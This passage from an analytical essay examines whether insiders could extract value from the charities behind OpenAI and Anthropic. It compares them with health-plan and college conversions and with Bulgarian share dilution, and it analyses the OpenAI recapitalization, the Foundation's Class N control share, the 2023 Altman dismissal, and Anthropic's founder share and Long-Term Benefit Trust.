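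The managers would have put in $1.5 million of their own money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. Health Net itself would have paid the charity the rest, about $106.5 million, over 15 years. After the plan became public, the hospital operator Humana offered $225 million. If that was a fair price, the new owners' $1.5 million investment would have given them a company worth roughly $118.5 million after subtracting the debt to the charity.

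The state rejected the valuation. Health Net refused the outside bids but had to raise its own offer to $300 million plus 80% of the new company's shares, according to an American Prospect article by a co-director of Consumers Union's West Coast office. Consumers Union had campaigned against the original price. The money and shares went to a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, and by 1996 were worth $800 million to $900 million, around eight times the managers' first offer.

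Insiders still made large gains. In 1992, 33 executives bought the other 20% for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million, 210 times the purchase price. Greaves had invested $300,000, and his stake was worth $31 million by then.

The executives paid $1.5 million for 20% of Health Net's shares, which implies that all the shares were worth $7.5 million in 1992. That may not have been absurd if the company had to borrow or owe most of the $300 million, since a company with debts close to its total value has little left for its shareholders. The executives could also have lost their whole investment if the company had defaulted, but they risked only $1.5 million for a fifth of any later gain. A fair test would have been to ask what an outside investor would pay for the same 20%.

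### Other health plans and the foundations they left

Earlier conversions had gone worse for the public. The American Prospect lists four, two of them outside California.

| Health plan | Value at conversion | Later market value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare, 1984 | $360,000 | $45 million within a year | 125 times |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care, 1984 | $100,000 | $20 million in 1986 | 200 times |
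| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis, 1985 | $4 million | $40 million in 1986 | 10 times |
| FHP, 1985 | $38 million | $135 million two years later | 3.6 times |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the charities' losses, because selling new shares raises a company's value by the amount of cash it brings in, and a campaigner would naturally choose striking examples. But neither point easily explains a 125-fold increase in under a year. According to the article, the cause was valuation methods that sometimes counted only tangible property and left out subscriber lists, contracts with doctors and the plan's name. An appraiser who valued an AI lab only by its computers and office leases would make the same mistake.

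Blue Cross of California used a structure somewhat like OpenAI's. In what it called a "restructuring", it moved about 90% of its assets into a new company, WellPoint, and kept 80% of the shares. Blue Cross argued that because the nonprofit still existed, it had not converted to a for-profit and owed nothing to a new charity. The state approved the plan in December 1992, and Blue Cross later agreed to give away at least $5 million a year for 20 years.

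A new state commissioner, Gary Mendoza, reopened the matter in 1993 and pressed Blue Cross to meet its charitable obligations. The settlement created two foundations with $3.3 billion between them. Their endowments later passed $4 billion, according to Governing, which also quotes WellPoint's general counsel: "the charitable interests were the beneficiaries of our good performance". The charity's shares did gain value as the business grew, but without Mendoza's intervention, the nonprofit might have kept holding them while giving away only a small fraction of their worth.

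California passed a law in 1995 modeled on the Blue Cross settlement. Conversions across the country eventually produced more than 134 foundations with over $15 billion in assets, according to Grantmakers In Health. A charity can therefore leave a business with a great deal of money, but nobody can tell from the size of an endowment whether the buyers paid full value.

OpenAI rejects the comparison with health plans, arguing that its nonprofit is not converting and that the actions its critics cite relied on laws specific to health care. The legal argument is serious, but the claim that it isn't converting is less reassuring because Blue Cross said the same. A more important difference is that, according to OpenAI, its nonprofit obtained an independent valuation and actively controls the company for a charitable purpose. However, Health Net also had an independent valuation, and later bids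 were up to twice as high.

### Colleges that became nonprofits

A charity can also lose value by overpaying when it buys from an insider. The best evidence comes from for-profit colleges that became nonprofits, often by selling themselves to a charity.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 59 such conversions between January 2011 and August 2020. Its report *IRS and Education Could Better Address Risks* (2020) found that former owners or officials were insiders in 17 of the 57 cases with enough information to tell. The colleges in those 17 cases received nearly $1.8 billion of the $2.3 billion in federal student aid that went to the converted colleges in 2018–19. In eight of the 17 cases, the buyer was a nonprofit created for the purchase, compared with one of the 40 conversions without insiders.

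GAO examined five of the insider conversions closely, choosing them partly because they looked risky. In all five, an insider who had owned part of the college stayed on as its president or chief executive, and the nonprofit borrowed the purchase price from the seller. Former owners also rented property to two of the colleges and sold services to three.

When the seller also provides the loan, interest adds to any overcharge, as with Anthropic's notes to Broadcom. A college's former owner may also be its president, who helps decide when the college can afford to pay him.

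The colleges' finances seemed to worsen after insider deals. All 16 colleges in such deals with available data passed the Department of Education's test of financial health the year before the sale, but 15 failed it in the year of the sale. Among the 40 colleges sold without insider involvement, 36 failed beforehand but only 14 failed afterward.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because 33 of those 40 colleges came from just two transactions, both involving groups close to bankruptcy. Those 33 had little room to get worse, and 26 of them later closed. The test also excludes intangible assets, so a college that borrows to buy a respected name and a list of students will score badly even if it paid a fair price.

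GAO did not audit the colleges to see whether insiders had improperly benefited. Officials at all five said they had used independent experts, and some former owners later forgave debts or donated buildings. But four of the five nonprofits had bought mostly intangible assets, which are hard to value. One of them later recorded a substantial loss on its purchase, citing a less favorable regulatory outlook.

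A former owner can remain involved after selling to a nonprofit. Carl Barney sold his colleges to the nonprofit Center for Excellence in Higher Education and became its chairman. *Nonprofit Conversions and Student Success*, published by the advocacy group Student Defense, reports that he financed $431 million of the sale and collected $5.1 million in rent. Barney replied that the nonprofit had inherited leases that predated the sale. "They were just legitimate expenses of the colleges," he said in The Chronicle's *How a For-Profit Tycoon Turned His Colleges Into Nonprofits*.

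The age of a lease doesn't show that its rent was reasonable. An old lease may be fair, and a college needs buildings whoever owns them, but a buyer independent of Barney could have renegotiated the lease or asked for a lower purchase price. Officials don't always have the information to judge such terms. GAO found that in two of 11 planned or completed insider purchases disclosed in applications for tax exemption, the IRS had approved the application without information such as the purchase price or an appraisal.

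## Shrinking the charity's share through caps and recapitalizations

A charity that takes shares in exchange for its technology keeps part of any later gain, but only while its share of the company stays intact. Insiders can shrink that share without changing the business itself, by having the company issue new shares, raise the limit on investors' returns, or exchange one kind of claim for another. Any of these is equity tunneling if insiders gain because the charity gives up more than it receives.

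### When dilution does harm

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, of which a charity owns 26. The company then sells 100 new shares to its managers. If they pay the fair price of $10 a share, the company is worth $2,000 and the charity owns 13% of it. The charity's percentage has halved, but its shares are still worth $260.

If the managers pay only $2 a share, the company is worth $1,200 and each share is worth $6. The charity's shares lose $104 in value, falling to $156, and the managers get shares worth $600 for $200.

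Raising the cap on investors' returns can also shrink the charity's stake, even if the company issues no new shares. If investors in a $1,000 company can collect at most $400, the charity that owns the rest has a claim worth $600. Raising the cap to $700 costs the charity $300.

### OpenAI's caps and payout order

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

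OpenAI's investors were to be paid before the nonprofit. Press reports in January 2023 described terms under which Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profit until it had recovered its investment. Microsoft and the other investors would then hold 49% each, and the nonprofit 2%. Because investors' returns were capped, the nonprofit would have received little from a moderate success and most of the money from an enormous one. Greg Brockman wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

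Press reports also described a later change that let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a $100 billion cap would pass $600 billion within ten years. The nonprofit's claim would shrink in any year when the caps rose by more dollars than the company's value did. A higher cap can still be fair if it persuades investors to provide money they would otherwise have withheld.

### The terms of the recapitalization

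When ordinary shares replaced these claims in October 2025, the Foundation's 26% of the company was worth about $130 billion and Microsoft's 27% about $135 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. Employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, and Sam Altman reportedly took no shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

The Foundation also received a warrant that, according to OpenAI, entitles it to more shares if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years", which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Because the condition depends on the price per share, OpenAI cannot meet it simply by selling new shares to raise the company's total value. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares.

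The charity's stake was larger than OpenAI first planned. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, puts the original proposal at roughly 10–20%. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a $100 billion stake, which would be 20% of a $500 billion company. The later increase suggests that the attorneys general or other critics improved the terms, although the September figure may have been only a rounded minimum.

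### What the Foundation has held since

By the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This $167 billion total made it the largest American charity by estimated assets.

The rights are probably the warrant, because OpenAI's 26% figure did not include them. Their value is much less certain than that of the shares because it depends on how many shares the Foundation would receive, how likely OpenAI is to meet the target, and how heavily the appraiser discounted a payment that may be 15 years away.

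OpenAI has since sold more shares, in a November 2026 round covered in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). If the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, the round alone would have reduced a 26% stake to about 25.8%. The stake would have been worth about $322 billion, the same as just before the sale, because the new investors paid full price.

Earlier funding rounds and shares issued to staff and suppliers have probably reduced the Foundation's percentage further, unless its agreements protect it from dilution. But the company's valuation has risen so much that the Foundation's shares are almost certainly worth more than at the end of 2025. A falling percentage would be evidence of tunneling only if OpenAI had sold shares for less than they were worth, and nobody has shown that it did.

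### Comparing the old claim with the new shares

Let *V* be the value of the whole company and *C* the most that all the holders of capped claims could ever collect. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's claim was worth V − C if the company was worth more than *C*, and nothing otherwise. Its new shares are worth 0.26V. Ignoring the warrant, the charity gains from the exchange when:

0.26V > V − C

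This is true only when V is less than C/0.74.

The table uses an illustrative *C* of $272 billion, an estimate from the financial columnist Matt Levine. Mowshowitz cites it in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* to argue that the charity received far too little. At that value of *C*, the exchange breaks even if the company is worth about $368 billion.

| Value of OpenAI | Old claim | New 26% stake | Charity's gain or loss |
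|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion | +$52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | −$98 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $978 billion | $325 billion | −$653 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.30 trillion | −$3.43 trillion |

At the October 2025 valuation, the charity loses $98 billion. The last two rows overstate its loss, because OpenAI would have needed more money to grow that large and had to give the new investors claims too.

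The result depends heavily on *C*. At a company value of $500 billion, the exchange breaks even if *C* is $370 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's figure was too low even at the time, and OpenAI raised more money afterward. If the capped claims had grown by another $98 billion by October 2025, the charity would have lost nothing by this test.

Uncertainty about OpenAI's value, by contrast, increases the charity's expected loss. If OpenAI has an equal chance of being worth $100 billion or $900 billion, its average value is still $500 billion. With *C* at $272 billion, the old claim pays either nothing or $628 billion, an average of $314 billion. The new shares pay $26 billion or $234 billion, an average of $130 billion. The charity's expected loss is therefore $184 billion, almost twice the figure in the table. Even with *C* at $370 billion, the old claim would be worth $265 billion on average.

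The charity's old claim was like an option because its value could not fall below zero and had no upper limit. That value came from the small chance of extreme success, which also attracted many of OpenAI's investors.

The nonprofit's long wait for its money does not make its old claim worth less than *V* − *C*, because the company's value, *V*, already accounts for the delay. *C* is not discounted in this way. A right to collect up to $272 billion over many years is worth less than $272 billion today, which leaves more of the company's value for the nonprofit.

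### The warrant and the price of control

If the warrant was worth $26.8 billion, the exchange breaks even at a company value of about $404 billion instead of $368 billion. At a value of $500 billion, the charity's loss falls from $98 billion to about $71 billion, and the charity would have gained if *C* had been more than about $343 billion.

The warrant would not come close to replacing the old claim if OpenAI were hugely successful. If the company were worth $5 trillion and *C* were still $272 billion, the Foundation would need almost 95% of it to match what it gave up. New investors' claims would lower that percentage, but they would have to be very large before the Foundation's 26% stake and warrant would match the old claim.

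The nonprofit gave up some control as well. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit could previously direct everything the business did. It now has less direct authority over decisions outside safety and security, and it has lost its exclusive claim to AGI.

If the control that the nonprofit gave up was worth $26.8 billion, that loss would exactly offset the value of the warrant. Dyck and Zingales found an average value of control of 14%, which would be $70 billion at a $500 billion company. The Foundation kept its most important power, the choice of directors, so what it gave up should be worth less than that. However, their figure measures what control is worth to a buyer seeking private benefits, and a charity might reasonably value its ability to steer the technology at much more.

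### Arguments that the charity received too little

Mowshowitz estimates the transfer at more than $250 billion and thinks one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion. As in the option example, he argues that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit owned most of that money. He leaves the full calculation to others.

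Mowshowitz also cites a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion if it builds AGI. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit nearly all of it. Mowshowitz calls it "deeply silly" to base a valuation on this projection. Setting a fair price would require multiplying the value of such an outcome by its probability, which nobody knows.

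In its September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen proposed a different test. It argued that OpenAI should pay at least the amount by which removing the caps had raised its value. If OpenAI would have been worth $350 billion with the caps and was worth $500 billion without them, the minimum payment would be $150 billion.

This test measures how much the company gained, which may differ from what the charity lost. In the $350 billion case, with *C* at $272 billion, the charity's old claim was worth $78 billion, so a stake of $130 billion would have left it better off. Public Citizen would give the charity the whole gain from the exchange, whereas unrelated parties would probably have divided it. But the charity could have refused, so a tough negotiator might have obtained a large part of the gain for it.

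Public Citizen also wanted the money to go to independent charities, because it regards OpenAI's nonprofit as a rubber stamp for the business. This objection would apply even at a fair price, since the nonprofit could use its $167 billion of shares in ways that mainly help the company. Its grants so far, about $41 million in 2025, are too small to show whether it will.

Any value the charity lost went to the owners of the other 74%. If the charity received $100 billion too little, Microsoft would have gained about $36 billion and employees and other investors about $64 billion, assuming gains proportional to their stakes. Some of those employees, including Brockman, were insiders, which satisfies one part of the test for tunneling. Another part, whether an unconnected party would have accepted the price, remains in dispute.

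Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited documents that OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and a warrant liability. The recapitalization may have contributed to this loss, but claims like these also become more valuable when the business grows, so the loss does not measure what the charity gave up.

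### The replies from OpenAI and the attorneys general

Taylor argues that the exchange gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it might have received nothing for many years, or nothing at all. A charity that wants to prepare the world for AGI could reasonably prefer $130 billion of shares now to a larger claim that pays out after AGI exists. OpenAI also expects the Foundation, through its shares and warrant, to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

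OpenAI's best argument may be that the caps were limiting its growth. Half of SoftBank's $40 billion investment depended on the restructuring and on lifting the caps, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, which gave Microsoft leverage over the terms, according to the same article. Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* reports that OpenAI faced a year-end deadline.

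Suppose the company was worth $500 billion without caps but would have been worth less with them. If *C* is $272 billion and the warrant is worth $26.8 billion, the charity gains from the exchange if the company would have been worth less than about $429 billion with the caps. That is only 14% below $500 billion, and losing access to large investors could plausibly have caused such a drop. The drop would have to be larger if the calculation included the old claim's value as an option.

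Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors while leaving the caps on money it had already received. He also doubts that earlier investors would have demanded refunds after the company's value had risen so much. This objection is serious because a need for new money does not explain why old investors should receive more. But it doesn't address Microsoft's leverage. If Microsoft could block the restructuring, the nonprofit might have had to give it something even though Microsoft had already invested.

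Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One of her aims was to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. The Foundation obtained access to the company's research, models and staff, which has some value not counted in its 26% stake.

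Jennings then issued a "Statement of No Objection". Her announcement gives no valuation of the old claim, the warrant or the control that the nonprofit gave up. In California, according to Mowshowitz, the board said the exchange was fair and the attorney general relied on OpenAI's representations. The two reviews make a grossly unfair price less likely, but they don't show how Moelis treated the chance of extreme success, which could change the valuation by more than $100 billion.

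Whitmer considers the result clearly better than OpenAI's original plan. He finds it harder to call a great deal compared with the old structure, and thinks it is a bad deal "compared to what OpenAI should have been". Based on the published figures, the charity probably gave up more financial value than it received, unless the capped claims were much larger than Levine estimated or the caps were seriously damaging the business. The evidence is too incomplete to establish that this was tunneling.

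### Bulgaria before and after its 2002 reform

*How Does Law Affect Finance?* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2010) examines equity tunneling in Bulgaria, where it was common and then largely stopped. Bulgaria privatized more than 1,000 companies in 1998 and gave many citizens small holdings. Of the 822 companies the study tracked, 560 made a large share issue, left the stock exchange, or did both.

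The study's model shows how much small shareholders lose from a cheap share issue. Let *i* be the number of new shares for each existing one, *d* the discount from their fair value, and *k* the fraction of their proportional entitlement that the small shareholders buy. The fraction of their wealth that they lose is:

d(1 − k) × i/(1 + i)

Sofarma, one of the most actively traded companies, issued new shares at 1 lev in December 2000, when its existing shares traded at around 13 lev. The number of shares rose by 536%, and Atanasov and colleagues estimate *k* at 0.67. If 13 lev was a fair price, the formula implies that the small shareholders as a group lost about 26% of their wealth. A shareholder who bought none of the new shares would have lost about 78%.

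Small shareholders had reason not to buy a 13-lev share for 1 lev. The notice periods were short, and a controller could later force them out at an even lower price, so buying more shares could mean losing more money.

The rules on forced sales, or freezeouts, were easy to evade. A controller had to offer at least the average market price of the previous three months, but if nobody had traded the shares in that time, he could take the company off the exchange without offering anything. In 386 of 492 delistings, the shares had not traded in those three months. Some other controllers appear to have lowered the average by trading large blocks with related parties. In seven examples, these trades averaged a discount of 81% and made up 89% of the volume.

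From 2002, companies had to give every shareholder tradable rights to buy new shares. A controller who wanted to buy out the minority shareholders needed approval from most of them and from the regulator. The regulator calculated a minimum fair price from the company's expected cash flows and comparisons with similar companies.

| Measure | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Small shareholders' purchases in large share issues, relative to their entitlement | About 0% | About 100% |
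| Average buyout price as a multiple of annual sales | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Buyout offers that the controller later raised | 0 of 10 | 10 of 21 |

After the reform, the average buyout price was 74% above the market price of the previous three months. The new rules are a likely cause, because 79 companies that were exempt from them, having already left the exchange, continued to dilute small shareholders. However, the study includes prices for only 31 buyout offers. Bulgaria also strengthened its regulator at about the same time, so the benefits of better rules are hard to separate from those of better enforcement.

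OpenAI's nonprofit was in a stronger position than a small Bulgarian shareholder because it controlled the company, its directors agreed to the exchange, and two attorneys general reviewed the terms. The exchange was also closer to a buyout than to a cheap share issue, since it replaced the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps with something else. Like the shares in a Bulgarian buyout, the nonprofit's old claim had no reliable market price. Bulgaria's regulator responded to this problem by calculating a minimum price, but the attorneys general have not published one for OpenAI.

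Tradable rights to buy new shares could protect the Foundation against future cheap share issues. A charity with little cash may be unable to buy its portion of a multibillion-dollar issue, but it could sell the right to do so. In the earlier example, the company sold new shares for $2 each that were worth $6 after the sale. If every shareholder had received one right for each existing share, each right would have been worth $4. The charity could have sold its 26 rights for $104, the amount it would otherwise have lost.

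After the reform, companies at high risk of equity tunneling became more valuable relative to their assets, but their reported profitability fell compared with that of safer companies. A company whose estimated risk was one standard deviation higher had a relative fall in return on assets of about five percentage points, when the average return was 4%. Atanasov and colleagues infer that controllers had started to take cash from the business because they could no longer take shares, though they cannot rule out another reason for the fall in profits.

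If they are right, protecting the Foundation's percentage would make it more important to check OpenAI's contracts with insiders.

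## Gaining control through boards, special shares and proxies

The OpenAI Foundation could keep its full percentage stake in OpenAI and still lose control of the company. Insiders could steer the choice of directors, or leave the board too poorly informed to question them, without changing the wording of the mission. A board may also be afraid to use powers it clearly has if key staff threaten to resign.

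Both labs are vulnerable to slow changes of this kind because the body at the top picks its own members. The Foundation has no owners, so its directors choose their successors, and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do the same. Six votes on an 11-member board, or three on a five-member trust, can decide every later appointment. Self-selection keeps investors from choosing the members, which is a good reason to use it. But if a chief executive wins the loyalty of a majority, nobody outside can vote that majority out.

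### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and on November 17, 2023, four of its six members removed Sam Altman from that job and from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed the remaining member, Greg Brockman, as chair, and he resigned from the company. OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

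Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of roughly 770, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Employees had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman then returned under a new board of Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

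After Altman's return, the charter was unchanged and the nonprofit could still dismiss its chief executive, but its directors now knew that the staff might leave if they did.

The old board may also have lacked information. Toner later said on a podcast that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor replied that an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

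The staff and Microsoft decided who would run OpenAI, although they had no formal vote on it. Still, it is a stretch to call this a theft of control. The directors had given a thin explanation for a drastic step, and an employee who cared only about the mission could reasonably have wanted to keep the organization together. The departing directors also won some concessions, since Altman and Brockman stayed off the first new board and D'Angelo kept his seat.

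### The Foundation's Class N share

Since OpenAI's recapitalization, the Foundation has controlled the company through a special share called Class N. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the share's powers in a memorandum with OpenAI, signed the day before the company announced the deal. The Foundation keeps its power over the company's board for as long as it holds this stock.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

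- change the public benefit in its charter, or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create most other kinds of share that vote for directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the holder of Class N

These approvals block the obvious ways to bypass the Foundation. For example, OpenAI could not create a share that lets a friendly investor elect half the board. Class B shares issued in an acquisition are an exception, so a large merger would require a close check of what those shares can vote on. The memorandum also gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but does not describe its power to remove them as "sole". Other stockholders might therefore have some power to remove directors too, though the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

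Delaware's attorney general wanted to stop investors' financial interests from diluting the safety mission, according to the state's Department of Justice. The company's directors must therefore consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive, which is a sensible answer to the problem Toner described.

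However, the strongest protections apply to safety, and most tunneling would not look like a safety matter. When deciding what to pay Helion for electricity, the company's directors would weigh the mission against stockholders' interests in the usual way. Bracy (2026) adds in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's charter does not define "safety and security decisions". An insider could argue that a particular contract falls outside the term.

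Bracy, whose coalition of over 50 organizations pressed California to intervene, also points out that Class N is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares. The Foundation could sell its entire economic stake and still choose every director. This protects its control from dilution, but a Foundation with no ordinary shares would lose nothing directly if the company overpaid an insider, so it would have less reason to check.

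The Foundation's board can also give up Class N. It must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, but the directors make the decision. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares. OpenAI has announced no such plan.

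### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation can supervise the company only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company's directors, but most of them are the same people. After Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, was appointed in September 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The other two are the minimum, because California and Delaware both required that Kolter and at least one other director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalization.

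Sharing directors between the Foundation and the company has advantages. Directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than a separate board of part-time philanthropists would, and they can carry out the Foundation's wishes directly. When the two organizations have the same goals, the overlap saves time and does no harm.

The shared directors have a conflict of interest when the Foundation and the company bargain with each other. For instance, the Foundation has a warrant for more of the company's shares and a right to use the company's staff and technology without charge. If the two disagreed about the terms of either, nine directors would have duties to both sides, and only two would be free to act for the charity alone. The California Attorney General anticipated part of this problem. If the two cannot agree on what services the charity reasonably needs, the Foundation's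 board decides, but the nine shared directors hold most of the votes on that board.

Shared directors must also take annual training on their duties to each organization, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, with no interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who meets that test. The conditions also require audit, pay and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors. These conditions are better than nothing, but they still rely heavily on the board to judge itself.

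*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) examines how boards behave when directors owe their seats to the sitting chief executive. It measures the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. At American companies where this share was higher, boards were less likely to dismiss chief executives for poor performance and paid them more. Even formally independent directors seemed to monitor the chief executive weakly if they had joined during that chief executive's tenure.

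Altman became chief executive in 2019, and D'Angelo is the only outside director who was on the board before then. By this measure, nearly the whole board is co-opted. But it is a crude measure for these labs. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding, so every Anthropic director would count as co-opted, even those selected by trustees with no financial interest. The study does suggest that listing a director as "independent" proves little.

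### Anthropic's five classes of stock

OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "Class N" for different kinds of stock. OpenAI's Class N is the Foundation's control share, while Anthropic's is stock without ordinary voting rights that Amazon, Google and other business partners hold.

| Share | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Class N | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all the company's directors | Separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares |
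| Anthropic Class A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| Anthropic Class N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| Anthropic Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| Anthropic Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
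| Anthropic Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters | None |

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' share shortly before the company applied to go public. Investors then bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. Together, these shares cannot outvote the founders' single share, which has no claim on profits.

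*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Class F decides general shareholder votes and the election of three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four. Neither group can easily make the largest decisions alone, because in Delaware a merger or a change to the charter generally needs approval from the board and then from stockholders. The trust's directors could refuse to propose a sale of the company, and the founders could vote down a sale the board did propose.

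Anthropic describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The argument has some force, because a company that hopes to hold back a dangerous product needs protection from shareholders who would rather sell it, and the founders have publicly championed safety. Keeping Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest suppliers, in Class N also prevents them from using their shares to pick directors who would approve their contracts.

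But Class F gives the founders a large wedge between their voting power and their ownership, and it will probably grow. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), and together they own about 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

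In the simple model of diversion, with legal protection (*k*) at 5 and a profit of $100 million, reducing a controller's stake from 10% to 2% raises the amount he diverts only slightly, from $18.0 million to $19.6 million. The model also has a term for how much a controller cares about the mission, and a person who gives away most of a fortune probably cares about something besides money. The pledges could therefore be a good sign about the founders' character, even though they slightly weaken the founders' financial incentive not to divert money.

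The founders hold this power as a group. If most of them cannot agree, Lichtenberg reports, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Four founders can therefore direct the vote now, and two could if only three were left. Two of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister.

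### How much the trust controls

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust for times when its decisions would have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". The trustees exert influence mainly through the directors they choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's application specifically denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

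A trust with the right to elect most of a board can still lack a majority of its sitting directors. One of the trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. While the seat stayed empty, his side could therefore win any ordinary vote that split the board this way.

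The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, and there is no evidence that anyone kept it open on purpose. Zinner also notes that filling one of the trust's four seats now requires additional approval. The trust may therefore have an unrestricted choice of only three of the seven directors.

Management also learns of new trustees before they are appointed. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and a majority of them appoints new ones after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's independence rules would normally exclude her, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust, which was created to be independent of management, has power over the board.

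Advance notice does not let the company veto a candidate, and it might simply help identify an unsuitable one. Still, a trustee who wants a good working relationship with the company could be reluctant to appoint someone its president dislikes. Two of the four sitting trustees, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined between June and October 2026. The trust has not yet faced a confrontation like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

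### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have long worried that investors could take away the trust's power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the details were public, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. If so, Amazon, Google and the venture capital firms might have threatened the trust without voting on a director.

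The charter itself offered more protection than this suggests. As of early October, loops found, it contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock to ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. From this, loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Anthropic has since published the agreement. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits to Anthropic's application. After reading the application, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that. This balance of power differs from the one Fortune described because it depends on the founders and staff instead of outside investors.

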